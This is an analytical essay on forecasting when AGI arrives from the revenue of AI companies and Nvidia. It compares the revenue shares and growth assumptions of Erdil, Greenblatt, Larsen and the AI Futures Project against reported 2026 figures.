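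The main dispute about the trend is why revenue has been growing. Most new products grow quickly while people are discovering them and slow down once most potential customers have signed up. Greenblatt expected AI to be different because most of its growth came from better models, which give existing customers more reason to pay. You and Bye describe growth that may come from both processes. ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplied OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then fell to threefold in 2024. A second burst began around the end of 2025, when coding agents (AI that writes and tests software largely by itself) became good enough for much wider use. Revenue can keep growing fast as long as advances like these continue and each one starts a new wave of adoption, but growth could slow sharply if coding was the last large market that current AI can enter.

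### The share that each forecast assumes

Both men were forecasting dates, but each had to choose a level of revenue first, and therefore a share of the economy.

| Milestone | Value of AI's work | Revenue assumed | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote work, Erdil | $20 trillion | $20 trillion | 18% of world |
| Full remote work, Greenblatt | $20 trillion | $2 trillion | 1.8% of world |
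| 20% of US GDP, Greenblatt | $6 trillion | $600 billion in the US | 2% of US |

Erdil and Greenblatt both derived their shares for the same milestone from the same wage bill, not from data on AI revenue. Erdil's share is 18% because he assumes AI firms collect the whole wage bill, and Greenblatt's is 1.8% because he assumes they collect a tenth of it. They use revenue growth only afterwards, to convert the share into a year. It would therefore be a mistake to quote either figure as a forecast of how large AI companies will be at AGI, and the circularity causes further problems for forecasts of a single company's revenue.

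Erdil's 18% is also an odd quantity because he extrapolates the revenue of Nvidia, a chip supplier. AI developers pay for chips with revenue from their own customers or with investors' money. If Nvidia sold $20 trillion of chips a year, a self-supporting AI industry would need to collect considerably more than that from its customers. Erdil switches between Nvidia's revenue and the whole industry's without adjusting for this difference.

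Both shares also apply to an economy in which AI has already taken over the work. Employers may need years to reorganise around AGI once it exists, so revenue in the year it arrives could be well below either threshold.

### What revenue has done since April 2025

Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than linearly. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, and the company's next release reported $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, up 103% on the year. Annualized revenue rose by $78 billion between those two quarters, almost four times the $20 billion per quarter that Erdil had observed.

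In the table, all three of Erdil's paths start at $141 billion a year in October 2024, and the middle path takes one year to double for the first time. Erdil did not do this calculation himself.

| Path | Nvidia's annualized revenue in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $300 billion |
| Growth falls 30% per doubling | $460 billion |
| Doubling every year | $560 billion |
| Actual | $463 billion |

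Actual revenue is almost exactly on the path that Erdil favoured, but the slowdown in growth that he expected hasn't started. Growth instead rose from 62% in the first year to 103% in the second.

Nvidia's orders suggest that it doesn't expect a slowdown soon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, the company's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and it expects to fulfil $203 billion of them in the financial year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs, so $203 billion of supplies could support roughly $800 billion in sales if they all went into products sold that year, compared with $463 billion a year at its current pace. However, these orders depend on customers who are themselves betting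 on future AI revenue, and Nvidia and its customers could all be wrong.

AI developers' revenue has grown faster than either Greenblatt's or Erdil's assumptions implied. If Greenblatt's $20 billion had tripled every year, it would have reached about $87 billion by late August 2026, or about $70 billion with Erdil's slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by then, even though Greenblatt's starting figure may have included other companies.

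This also casts doubt on Erdil's claim about revenue per chip. The two developers' combined revenue rose sixteenfold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while Nvidia's annual sales slightly more than tripled in the two years to October. Revenue per chip has probably risen, although the developers may also be using a larger share of the world's chips.

Growth has slowed since August. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports an $81 billion run rate from a filing in which Anthropic also warned that its growth could fall sharply. Adding OpenAI's roughly $50 billion gives $131 billion. If about three months separate that total from the earlier $105 billion, the two companies' combined run rate was growing about 2.4-fold a year, well below the 7.5-fold pace of early 2026 and somewhat below Greenblatt's threefold trend. The 2.4 is approximate because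 the dates and accounting behind these totals are imprecise.

The companies' own plans are also more modest than threefold annual growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a 2028 revenue target for Anthropic of $190 billion to $200 billion. If OpenAI earned as much, the two companies would together earn about $400 billion that year. Tripling every year from August 2026 would give them about $800 billion by mid-2028, and even Erdil's slowdown, starting from threefold growth, would give $500 billion. OpenAI is aiming higher for now. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But it also says the company's November run rate was nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter.

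Erdil gave his other well-known estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying he expected AI that could directly replace a remote worker "around 2045". The interview and the essay date from about the same time, before AI revenue in 2026 was known. By then he had co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### Both forecasts from 2026 revenue

The table below applies the two methods to the developers' combined $105 billion in August 2026. Neither Erdil nor Greenblatt made this calculation. One column assumes that revenue keeps tripling every year. The other starts at that rate, but each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last. The first row keeps Greenblatt's assumption that half of revenue comes from the US.

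| Worldwide revenue at the milestone | Threefold growth | Growth falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion (20% of US GDP, Greenblatt) | 2.2 years, late 2028 | 3.8 years, mid-2030 |
| $2 trillion (remote work, Greenblatt) | 2.7 years, spring 2029 | 5.3 years, late 2031 |
| $20 trillion (remote work, Erdil) | 4.8 years, mid-2031 | 21 years, mid-2047 |

Erdil's forecast of a decades-long wait depends on two assumptions: that AI revenue must reach $20 trillion and that its growth will slow. Removing the slowdown, or keeping it but using Greenblatt's $2 trillion instead, moves the date to 2031. Most of the argument in 2025 was about whether growth would slow, but how much of AI's value its sellers keep matters about as much.

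If revenue grows at a constant rate, the assumed share of world output hardly affects the date. Raising the share tenfold, from 1.8% to 18%, delays the date by only 2.1 years, so someone who knew the date of AGI to within a year or two would still know very little about the share. If revenue instead starts at $131 billion and multiplies by 2.4 each year, the recent pace, it reaches $2 trillion around the end of 2029 and $20 trillion in 2032.

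The results in the slow column depend much more on the assumptions. Erdil could have meant that the annual growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, from 200% to 140% to 98%. Growth would then slow more gradually, and revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 14 years. Starting from Nvidia's revenue of $463 billion instead of the developers' revenue also gives about 14 years.

The $20 trillion target will also grow, because it is today's wage bill and wages rise with the economy. If wages rise by 3% a year, the target will be 16% higher after five years, which adds less than two months to the forecast if AI revenue triples every year. After two decades the target will have nearly doubled, while AI revenue on the slow path will be growing by only about 10% a year. On that path, revenue would catch up with the wages of remote workers after about 38 years, in the mid-2060s.

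## A revenue range for the leading company at AGI

Erdil and Greenblatt derived a level of revenue from remote workers' wages and used it to calculate a date. Early in 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated the level directly. He argued that the leading AI company's annual revenue will be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives, which is between 0.09% and 9% of today's gross world product.

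The range was one step in an argument about timing:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years and reached about $10 billion at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
2. The leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. Therefore AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

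Larsen took the argument seriously but did not fully accept it. He thought growth would probably slow, though he could imagine it continuing until AGI. He trusted the revenue range more than almost any other way of judging how near AGI is, because revenue reflects what AI does for paying customers, while nobody knows which benchmark score corresponds to AGI.

Larsen defined AGI as AI that, working alone, would make faster progress in AI research than people working alone. A developer could reach this point before selling much AI to law firms or hospitals, since it can use its models for its own research. He thought the argument worked for any reasonable definition of AGI, but his own definition supports a lower share than one that requires AI to do every remote job.

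### Where the two bounds come from

Larsen chose the lower bound because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely to him. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026, so if AGI came later, the leading company would be earning more than that. Larsen thus used the growth rate to convert a belief about the date into dollars, and his conclusion that AGI will not arrive before the end of 2026 repeats his assumption. If Anthropic had been growing threefold a year, the same reasoning would have given a lower bound of $30 billion.

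The upper bound rests on an argument about size. Larsen reasoned that if one company earned about 10% of gross world product, the whole AI industry would probably account for 50% to 100%, and AI doing that much of the world's work would surely be AGI. This assumes that the leader has only 10% to 20% of the industry's revenue. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had about a third, with a revenue run rate of $65 billion in a generative AI market that You and Bye put at nearly $200 billion. If a leader with that share earned 9% of gross world product, the industry would earn about 27%.

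The tenfold trend makes the assumption harder to defend. One reply to Larsen pointed out that if Anthropic stays on that trend and OpenAI only meets its projections, Anthropic will earn $10 trillion at the end of 2028 and OpenAI $800 billion. Their combined revenue would equal about 10% of world output, far short of 50%.

The upper bound of $10 trillion is half of what Erdil estimates the world pays people in jobs they can do from home. That makes it plausible even if AI makes up far less than the whole economy.

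### The puppy objection

One critic thought the argument was circular because, if Anthropic can only earn $10 trillion by building AGI, anyone who predicts that revenue has already predicted AGI. The critic compared it to arguing that a puppy must be a mutant because it has doubled in size over the past few weeks and, on that trend, will grow larger than any normal dog could.

If revenue can't reach $10 trillion by 2028 without AGI, then reaching it can't be more likely than AGI by 2028. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 5% chance must give that revenue a chance of 5% or less. Showing them the revenue trend will not change their mind, because they expect growth to slow.

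A defender replied that everyone knows puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy, so critics should say which premise is false. The critic granted that the conclusion might be true and objected only to treating the revenue forecast as separate evidence for it. Another participant suggested dropping the word AGI and claiming only that Claude will take over much of the economy within a few years if its revenue keeps growing at this rate, and the critic accepted this.

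The objection is correct about revenue that nobody has earned yet, but revenue already earned can be evidence. Suppose a forecaster began 2026 believing there was a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. She also thought that ninefold revenue growth in ten months, roughly what Anthropic achieved, was three times as likely if AGI was that close as if it was not. After seeing that growth, she should raise her estimate to 43%. If she thought coding tools would have sold just as well either way, she should stay at 20%. The disagreement is about that ratio, and extending the revenue trend doesn't settle it.

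The circularity is also worse at the top of the range than at the bottom. You and Bye think that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion in annual revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if it stops improving then. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend to several hundred billion dollars without assuming AGI, but going from there to $10 trillion in a year or two requires assuming something close to AGI.

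The objection matters less for estimating how large AI companies will be at AGI, because Larsen could be wrong about when Anthropic will earn $10 trillion and still be right that AGI will exist by the time it does.

### Earning trillions without AGI

Larsen claimed that a company with AGI will earn at least $100 billion, not that any company earning that much must have AGI. One commenter thought the lower bound should be at least $1 trillion, pointing out that Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year and Toyota's is about $330 billion, though neither is close to AGI. These examples don't contradict Larsen's claim, but they do confirm that $100 billion has no special connection to AGI. Another participant replied that if Walmart's sales doubled, it would mostly have taken customers from other shops, whereas AI companies are creating new kinds of spending.

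Slow adoption is a more serious problem for the upper bound. One critic guessed that the world spends about $10 trillion a year on engineers, doctors, lawyers and similar experts. Given ten years to spread, AI slightly better than today's might capture much of that spending while still being worse than people at writing or AI research. A defender of the range replied that a company could earn $10 trillion only if nearly every industry used its models, and that any major weakness would keep some industries from using them.

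The same defender then conceded that AI not much better than today's might earn a company $10 trillion in a decade, and narrowed the claim to companies that earn that much by 2029. Such a company must have AGI, the defender argued, because there would not have been time to build products around a weaker AI and reorganise whole industries. AI that could directly replace a professional would need much less of this preparation.

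That concession makes the upper bound depend on how quickly AI revenue rises. If it rises very quickly, AGI probably arrives before the leading company earns $10 trillion, but if it rises slowly, the company could pass $10 trillion without AGI, and its share when AGI arrives could be well above 9%. The range therefore holds only if AGI comes soon, which is what Larsen was using it to show.

Another commenter expected people to keep doing much of the world's skilled manual work even when Claude's revenue reached 10% of world output. This does not affect Larsen's range, since his definition concerns AI research, but it is another reason to doubt that the industry could reach 50% to 100% of world output before robots improve.

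### Can revenue keep growing tenfold?

Anthropic's accounts support the growth premise up to 2025. Its annual revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. Its run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then slowed, but the run rate still reached about $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion on October 31, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion at the start of the year would have produced $61 billion by the end of October, so Anthropic was about a third ahead of the trend.

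Such fast growth has few precedents. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that Anthropic passed $10 billion in revenue in under four years, while the software companies ServiceNow, Shopify and Palo Alto Networks took 18 to 20 years. During the COVID pandemic, the video-call company Zoom doubled its revenue in a quarter from a run rate of over $1 billion, and the vaccine maker Moderna more than doubled its revenue in a quarter from about $7 billion. Growth at both companies then collapsed. Nvidia's revenue has kept doubling every year at well over $100 billion, but it sells chips for the same AI boom, so it is not an independent precedent.

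Anthropic grew faster than Zoom or Moderna, from a higher starting point and without an emergency driving demand. But its customers could leave quickly. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments.

Some of Anthropic's growth also came from catching up with OpenAI and overtaking it, which is why You and Bye prefer to track the two companies together. Anthropic now has about 62% of their combined run rate, so winning all of OpenAI's customers would raise its revenue by only about 60%.

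The table shows when Anthropic would pass each level, starting from $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

| Growth from October 2026 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (Larsen's trend) | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 4.7-fold a year (third-quarter growth, continued) | December 2026 | mid-2028 | end of 2029 |
| 2.4-fold a year (run rate from July to October, continued) | January 2027 | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |
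| Threefold, twofold and 1.5-fold for a year each, then 25% a year | January 2027 | spring 2031 | 2041 |

The last row follows the course that You and Bye say is natural to expect for a maturing industry. The dates for $100 billion hardly differ, but those for $10 trillion are up to 13 years apart. Larsen's range covers only two years because he assumed very fast growth.

Investors do not seem to expect the top row. Anthropic was worth about $1.66 trillion on December 4, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site. Suppose that a company earning $10 trillion at the end of 2028 would be worth only one year's sales, a low multiple for a technology company. An investor who wanted a return of 25% a year would then pay $6.4 trillion for it today, so the actual price leaves room for at most about a one-in-four chance. (This assumes that shareholders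 would get to keep the money in such a world, which they may doubt.)

#### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the weak third quarter to the quality of Anthropic's models. Customers disliked several recent versions of Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter, and the 14% rise in October fits that forecast.

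Model quality could explain why Anthropic stopped gaining on OpenAI in the third quarter, when both companies grew by nearly half, according to the German article's figures. Model quality is a weaker explanation for why growth in their combined revenue slowed to about 48% that quarter, from at least 60% in the second quarter on the same figures. The 60% minimum assumes that OpenAI's sales did not fall in the second quarter.

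The next run rate may also be hard to interpret. Anthropic warns in its filing that run rate is seasonal around the holidays, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), so a low December figure would be weak evidence of a further slowdown.

#### Progress and diffusion

How long this growth can last depends partly on whether it comes from better models or from wider use of existing ones, which You and Bye call progress and diffusion. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This seems to point to progress, but customers usually switch to the newest model when it comes out, so the figure could be high even if new models brought in no extra money.

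Net revenue retention is more informative. It compares what a group of customers pays now with what they paid a year earlier. The Legal 500 reports about 900% for Anthropic, so these customers were paying roughly nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year before. If the two figures cover similar periods and customers, those who were already customers a year earlier account for nearly two-thirds of current revenue.

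So most of the growth came from existing customers spending more, rather than from diffusion to new customers. But diffusion within a customer also raises spending, as when a bank buys Claude for 50 programmers and later for 5,000. Separating progress from diffusion would require knowing how much these customers would have spent if the models had stayed the same, which cannot be worked out from Anthropic's accounts.

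#### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye calculate that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps tripling every year, it will equal the size of today's world economy in about six years. They use this admittedly naive calculation to show that either growth slows within that time or AI reshapes the economy.

Signs of a limit should appear earlier. In less than four years on the same trend, the two companies' revenue would match a year's growth in the world economy. From about then on, their revenue could keep tripling only if customers cut other spending to pay for AI or the world economy started growing much faster.

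### The limit from computing power

AI companies need computing power to serve customers, so their revenue equals their computing power multiplied by what they earn from each unit of it. A reply to Larsen questioned tenfold growth on this basis. According to the reply, Anthropic had grown largely by devoting a larger share of its existing computing power to customers, which it cannot do indefinitely, and its total computing power would only about triple in 2027. For revenue to grow tenfold that year, each unit would also have to earn 3.3 times as much, and earnings per unit would have to rise by the same factor again in 2028.

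For a while, revenue per unit did rise that fast. In 2023 Anthropic's computing cost ten times its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026), which is about $0.10 of revenue per dollar of computing. In the first half of 2025 the company had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Franzen, or $0.50 per dollar. A year later the ratio was $1.82, 3.7 times as high.

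Computing costs then rose by 78% in the third quarter and revenue by 47%, The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* reports, so revenue per dollar of computing fell by 17%. This may be partly because Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic could raise the ratio again by serving customers with some of the computing it now uses for research and training. That could perhaps double what it serves, but only once, and its models would soon fall behind.

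The next table assumes that Anthropic's computing power triples in each of the two years after October 2026.

| Revenue per unit of computing, each year | Run rate after two years | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $730 billion | 0.7% |
| Rises by half | $1.6 trillion | 1.5% |
| Doubles | $2.9 trillion | 2.7% |
| Rises 3.3-fold | $8 trillion | 7% |

If AGI arrives by late 2028, the leading company will therefore probably be in the lower half of Larsen's range or not far above its middle. Anthropic's contracts also suggest this. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year from September 30. At $1.82 of revenue per dollar spent, that supports about $129 billion of sales. Earning $10 trillion a year at the same ratio would require $5.5 trillion of computing a year, about twelve times Nvidia's current annual sales.

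Anthropic can sign more contracts for computing, but Franzen notes that cloud providers have at times refused to supply as much as it wanted. Rivals could relieve the shortage by leasing chips to Anthropic. If Anthropic earned far more per chip than OpenAI, OpenAI would make more money by doing this than by using its chips itself.

Limited computing power is a good reason to doubt tenfold growth, but it also strengthens the link between revenue and AGI. When chips are scarce, a company can multiply its revenue a hundredfold in two years only if its AI does far more valuable work per chip, as one would expect of AI approaching human ability.

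### If the leader passes $100 billion without AGI

Anthropic's revenue needs to grow 23% from its October level to pass $100 billion. That could easily happen without anyone agreeing that AGI has arrived, because a company can earn that much from a fairly narrow business. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

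Larsen's definition would not settle the matter either, because no company will have all its researchers stop work to test whether its AIs make faster progress alone. If people later decide that AGI already existed in October 2026, the leading company's share at AGI was 0.07%, slightly below his range.

Larsen gave $100 billion as a minimum, so passing it without AGI narrows the range but does not refute the forecast. Suppose a forecaster accepts the range and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive during any doubling of revenue within it. As the leading company's revenue rises without AGI, her estimates change as follows.

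| Revenue passed without AGI | Median revenue at AGI | Share of world output | Chance of AGI before revenue next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.9% | 15% |
| $300 billion | $1.7 trillion | 1.6% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 2.9% | 30% |
| $3 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 5% | 58% |

If revenue grows and AGI still hasn't arrived, she should expect the leading company to be larger when it does. She also becomes more confident that AGI will come before the next doubling, but only because she has ruled out revenue above $10 trillion. If revenue takes ten years to reach $3 trillion, the growth could come from slow adoption of weaker AI, and she would have to raise that ceiling. With a ceiling of $30 trillion, the 58% probability in the last row falls to 30%.

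## The AI Futures Project's revenue forecasts

Larsen wrote *AI 2027* with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and the group has updated its forecasts several times since. Its forecasters have linked advanced AI to annual revenues from under $100 billion to $100 trillion. The range is wide mostly because the forecasts use different milestones. A company can automate its own programming long before AI has taken over the economy.

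### Revenue in *AI 2027*

The scenario came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which stands for whichever developer is in the lead. In March 2027 OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, AI that programs as well as its best engineers but faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is a slightly lower bar, and the group's later calculations imply that OpenBrain clears it around the end of 2026. (The forecasters say that at 75% of the scenario's pace the real milestone would come in mid-2027, which is about 20 months of scenario time after April 2025.)

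OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 is $45 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, worked out how the leading company could be earning $100 billion a year by mid-2027. If revenue grows smoothly between those two figures, it reaches about $80 billion a year in March 2027. If the $45 billion is instead a run rate for the end of 2026, revenue is lower at both milestones. Either way, OpenBrain earns between $45 billion and $80 billion a year when AI takes over its coding, or 0.04% to 0.07% of world output.

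Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argued in 2020 that AGI could arrive before AI changes GDP much. The scenario fits that view because OpenBrain first uses its best AI for internal research, which brings in no sales.

FutureSearch expected superhuman coders to take about three times longer to arrive than the other forecasters expected. One of its main points was that "Commercial Success May Trump the Race to AGI". A developer with a very profitable consumer product may give that product the staff and chips it would otherwise have used to automate research. The developer would then reach AGI later, and would probably be larger when it did.

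When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in February 2026, revenue was at about 80% of the predicted level, while AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of its predicted level. In August the forecasters said the speed-up looked so far behind partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

One of them later said that actual revenue had overtaken the scenario's forecast, and Anthropic's accounts support this. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if its annual run rate stayed at October's $81 billion for the rest of the year, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion, more than the $45 billion the scenario forecast for OpenBrain.

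So by October Anthropic was earning roughly what OpenBrain earns in March 2027, when its coding is fully automated. But in August the most bullish of the group's forecasters expected the automated coder to be more than a year away. Revenue has grown faster relative to coding ability than it does in the scenario, which is a reason to expect the real leader to be bigger than OpenBrain at the same milestone.

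### Extending revenue to the size of the economy

The group's next use of revenue was much cruder. In a short calculation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), frontier AI companies earn about $20 billion a year, and their revenue grows 4.1-fold annually, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At the same growth rate, the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026 would reach $100 trillion in the summer of 2031, about half a year earlier.

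The $100 trillion figure is about 91% of today's gross world product, a share that is again assumed rather than estimated. The forecasters admitted there was something silly about the method, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. They still gave it some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's model, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that revenue deserved more emphasis. He said it is harder to game than a benchmark and has a clearer threshold for AGI, revenue about as large as GDP.

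Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, considered revenue much weaker evidence than the model, and he didn't think the revenue threshold was any clearer than that of the coding tests the model relied on. He asked which company's revenue trend a forecaster should extend, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. He also thought forecasters shouldn't assume that revenue will keep growing at a constant percentage rate, because start-ups usually slow down as they get bigger. A forecaster could look instead at how other fast-growing start-ups have fared, but none has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so that method would predict that AGI never comes. Lifland didn't see how anyone could predict changes in the revenue trend without thinking about what AI will be able to do.

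You agreed that most successful start-ups slow down after a short burst of growth, and he thought this made a long burst informative. Most companies find one product that sells and don't keep improving it dramatically, so a developer that keeps growing very fast must be turning better AI into new successes. He suggested watching for revenue that still more than doubles each year at around $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have since passed that level, and their recent growth of about 2.4-fold a year is slightly above his threshold.

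You's threshold is less convincing. Revenue the size of GDP would be a very strong sign of AGI, but AGI could exist for years before its sellers earned that much. Kokotajlo sided mostly with Lifland, though he thought the two methods were close in quality and mixed them in his own forecast.

### Revenue as a function of capability

The group's main model forecasts how fast AI will improve, so it needs a threshold for how capable an automated coder must be. At first the group set this threshold using only time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes half the time. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. METR's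 *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this assumption alone could move the group's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives, one of which is revenue. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the leading developer now earns *R*₀ a year and the best model scores *E*₀, its revenue when the best model scores *E* is

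*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15).

The forecasters then guess the leading company's annual revenue when it first has an automated coder, find the ECI score that corresponds to that revenue, and use the rest of the model to estimate when AI will reach that score. This partly answers Lifland's earlier objection, because if data-centre construction slows or AI starts to speed up AI research, the capability forecast changes and so does the revenue forecast.

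In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic had just reached a run rate of $65 billion. The formula gives a run rate of $650 billion a year later, when the ECI would be 176. A run rate of $1 trillion corresponds to an ECI of 161 + 15 × log₁₀(1,000/65) = 179. At the projected rate, AI would reach that score in October 2027.

#### Why the forecasters assume slower growth

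If ECI scores rise 15 points a year and revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, revenue grows tenfold a year, which is Larsen's trend. Lifland and colleagues didn't believe this would last and used a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year instead. With ECI still rising 15 points a year, that means revenue grows tenfold for about every 18 to 21 points.

The forecasters wanted to allow for causes of revenue growth other than capability. A developer can also increase revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, or by earning a higher margin on each answer its models produce. If better AI multiplied revenue by six in a year and these other changes multiplied it by 1.7, revenue would rise about tenfold. Only the sixfold growth from better AI would continue once the developer had no more chips to move or margin to gain. The forecasters added that revenue might not be an exponential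 function of ECI even with everything else held constant.

Another, simpler reason to prefer the lower rate is that the model describes whichever company is in the lead, while tenfold growth describes only Anthropic, which started out behind OpenAI. The leader's run rate rose from about $5.5 billion at the start of 2025, when OpenAI led, to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, when Anthropic did. That is about a twelvefold rise in 19 months, or 4.8-fold a year. If ECI was rising by 15 points a year throughout, each tenfold rise in the leader's revenue corresponded to a rise of about 22 ECI points.

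The fit is also weak evidence because revenue and ECI have both climbed steadily for several years, and any two such series will appear closely related. To learn whether capability drives revenue, forecasters need periods when one speeds up and the other doesn't.

The table shows when the leading company would pass each level, starting from $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

| Revenue | Share of world output | Tenfold a year | Sevenfold | Fivefold |
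|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 0.3% | April 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| $1 trillion | 0.9% | October 2027 | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| $10 trillion | 9% | October 2028 | March 2029 | September 2029 |

#### The revenue that goes with an automated coder

Kokotajlo's dates give a rough idea of how large a company he had in mind. In April he moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he moved it to November 2027, one month earlier than the model's estimate, and noted that all three ways of setting the milestone gave basically the same date. If Anthropic's revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year until December 2027, it reaches $600 billion to $950 billion, or 0.5% to 0.9% of world output. This inference from his dates assumes a constant growth rate, whereas in the model progress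 speeds up as AI automates research.

That is roughly ten times what OpenBrain earns when AI automates its coding. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. If revenue grew fivefold every year until then, the leading company would earn about $3 trillion, or 3% of world output. Lifland's median was January 2030, and by then the same growth would give $15 trillion, which is hard to believe for a company that has only automated coding. Anyone who expects a late date must therefore expect revenue growth to slow, or AI to sell extremely well before it can replace programmers.

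Anthropic's revenue has so far grown more slowly than the forecasts assumed. Three months after July, its run rate was $81 billion, compared with $116 billion under the original fit and $97 billion to $106 billion under growth of five to seven times a year. One quarter is little evidence, particularly when customers were unhappy with several versions of Claude, but the shortfall is large for so short a time.

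### Why revenue counts for less than coding uplift

The other alternative Lifland and colleagues added in August is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They average the three methods, giving uplift the most weight.

Kokotajlo's version of the calculation predicts an automated coder in May 2028. He thinks AI now doubles engineers' speed, which is an uplift of 2. Because an uplift of 1 means no benefit, he tracks uplift minus 1, which he thinks doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

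The forecasters prefer this method mainly because they have a better idea of where the extrapolation should stop. An automated coder is by definition AI that matters more to a company than its programmers, so it must speed up coding a great deal, but the definition doesn't specify the company's revenue. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability than time horizon, since it depends on prices, competition and sales to people who never write code.

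However, nobody knows the present uplift very well. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, but they may be biased. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's other numbers give autumn 2027 if today's uplift is 4, and spring 2029 if it is 1.2.

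Revenue has the opposite problem, because Anthropic's starting point is well documented but the end point could plausibly be $300 billion or $10 trillion. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, those levels are about two years apart, so the two methods leave a similar amount of doubt about the date. For a private company, even the starting point can be uncertain. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that AI shares fell in October 2026 after news that OpenAI was earning much less than people had believed.

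The agreement between the three methods made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The forecasters acknowledged that they might still have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The methods also overlap, since each one only sets how capable an automated coder must be, and the same model of chips, staff and research then converts that into a date.

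The agreement is even weaker evidence about the share. When revenue grows sixfold a year, tripling the revenue assumed for an automated coder delays its forecast arrival by only seven months, so Kokotajlo could have been wrong about the revenue by a factor of three and still found that the dates roughly matched.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later the group moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

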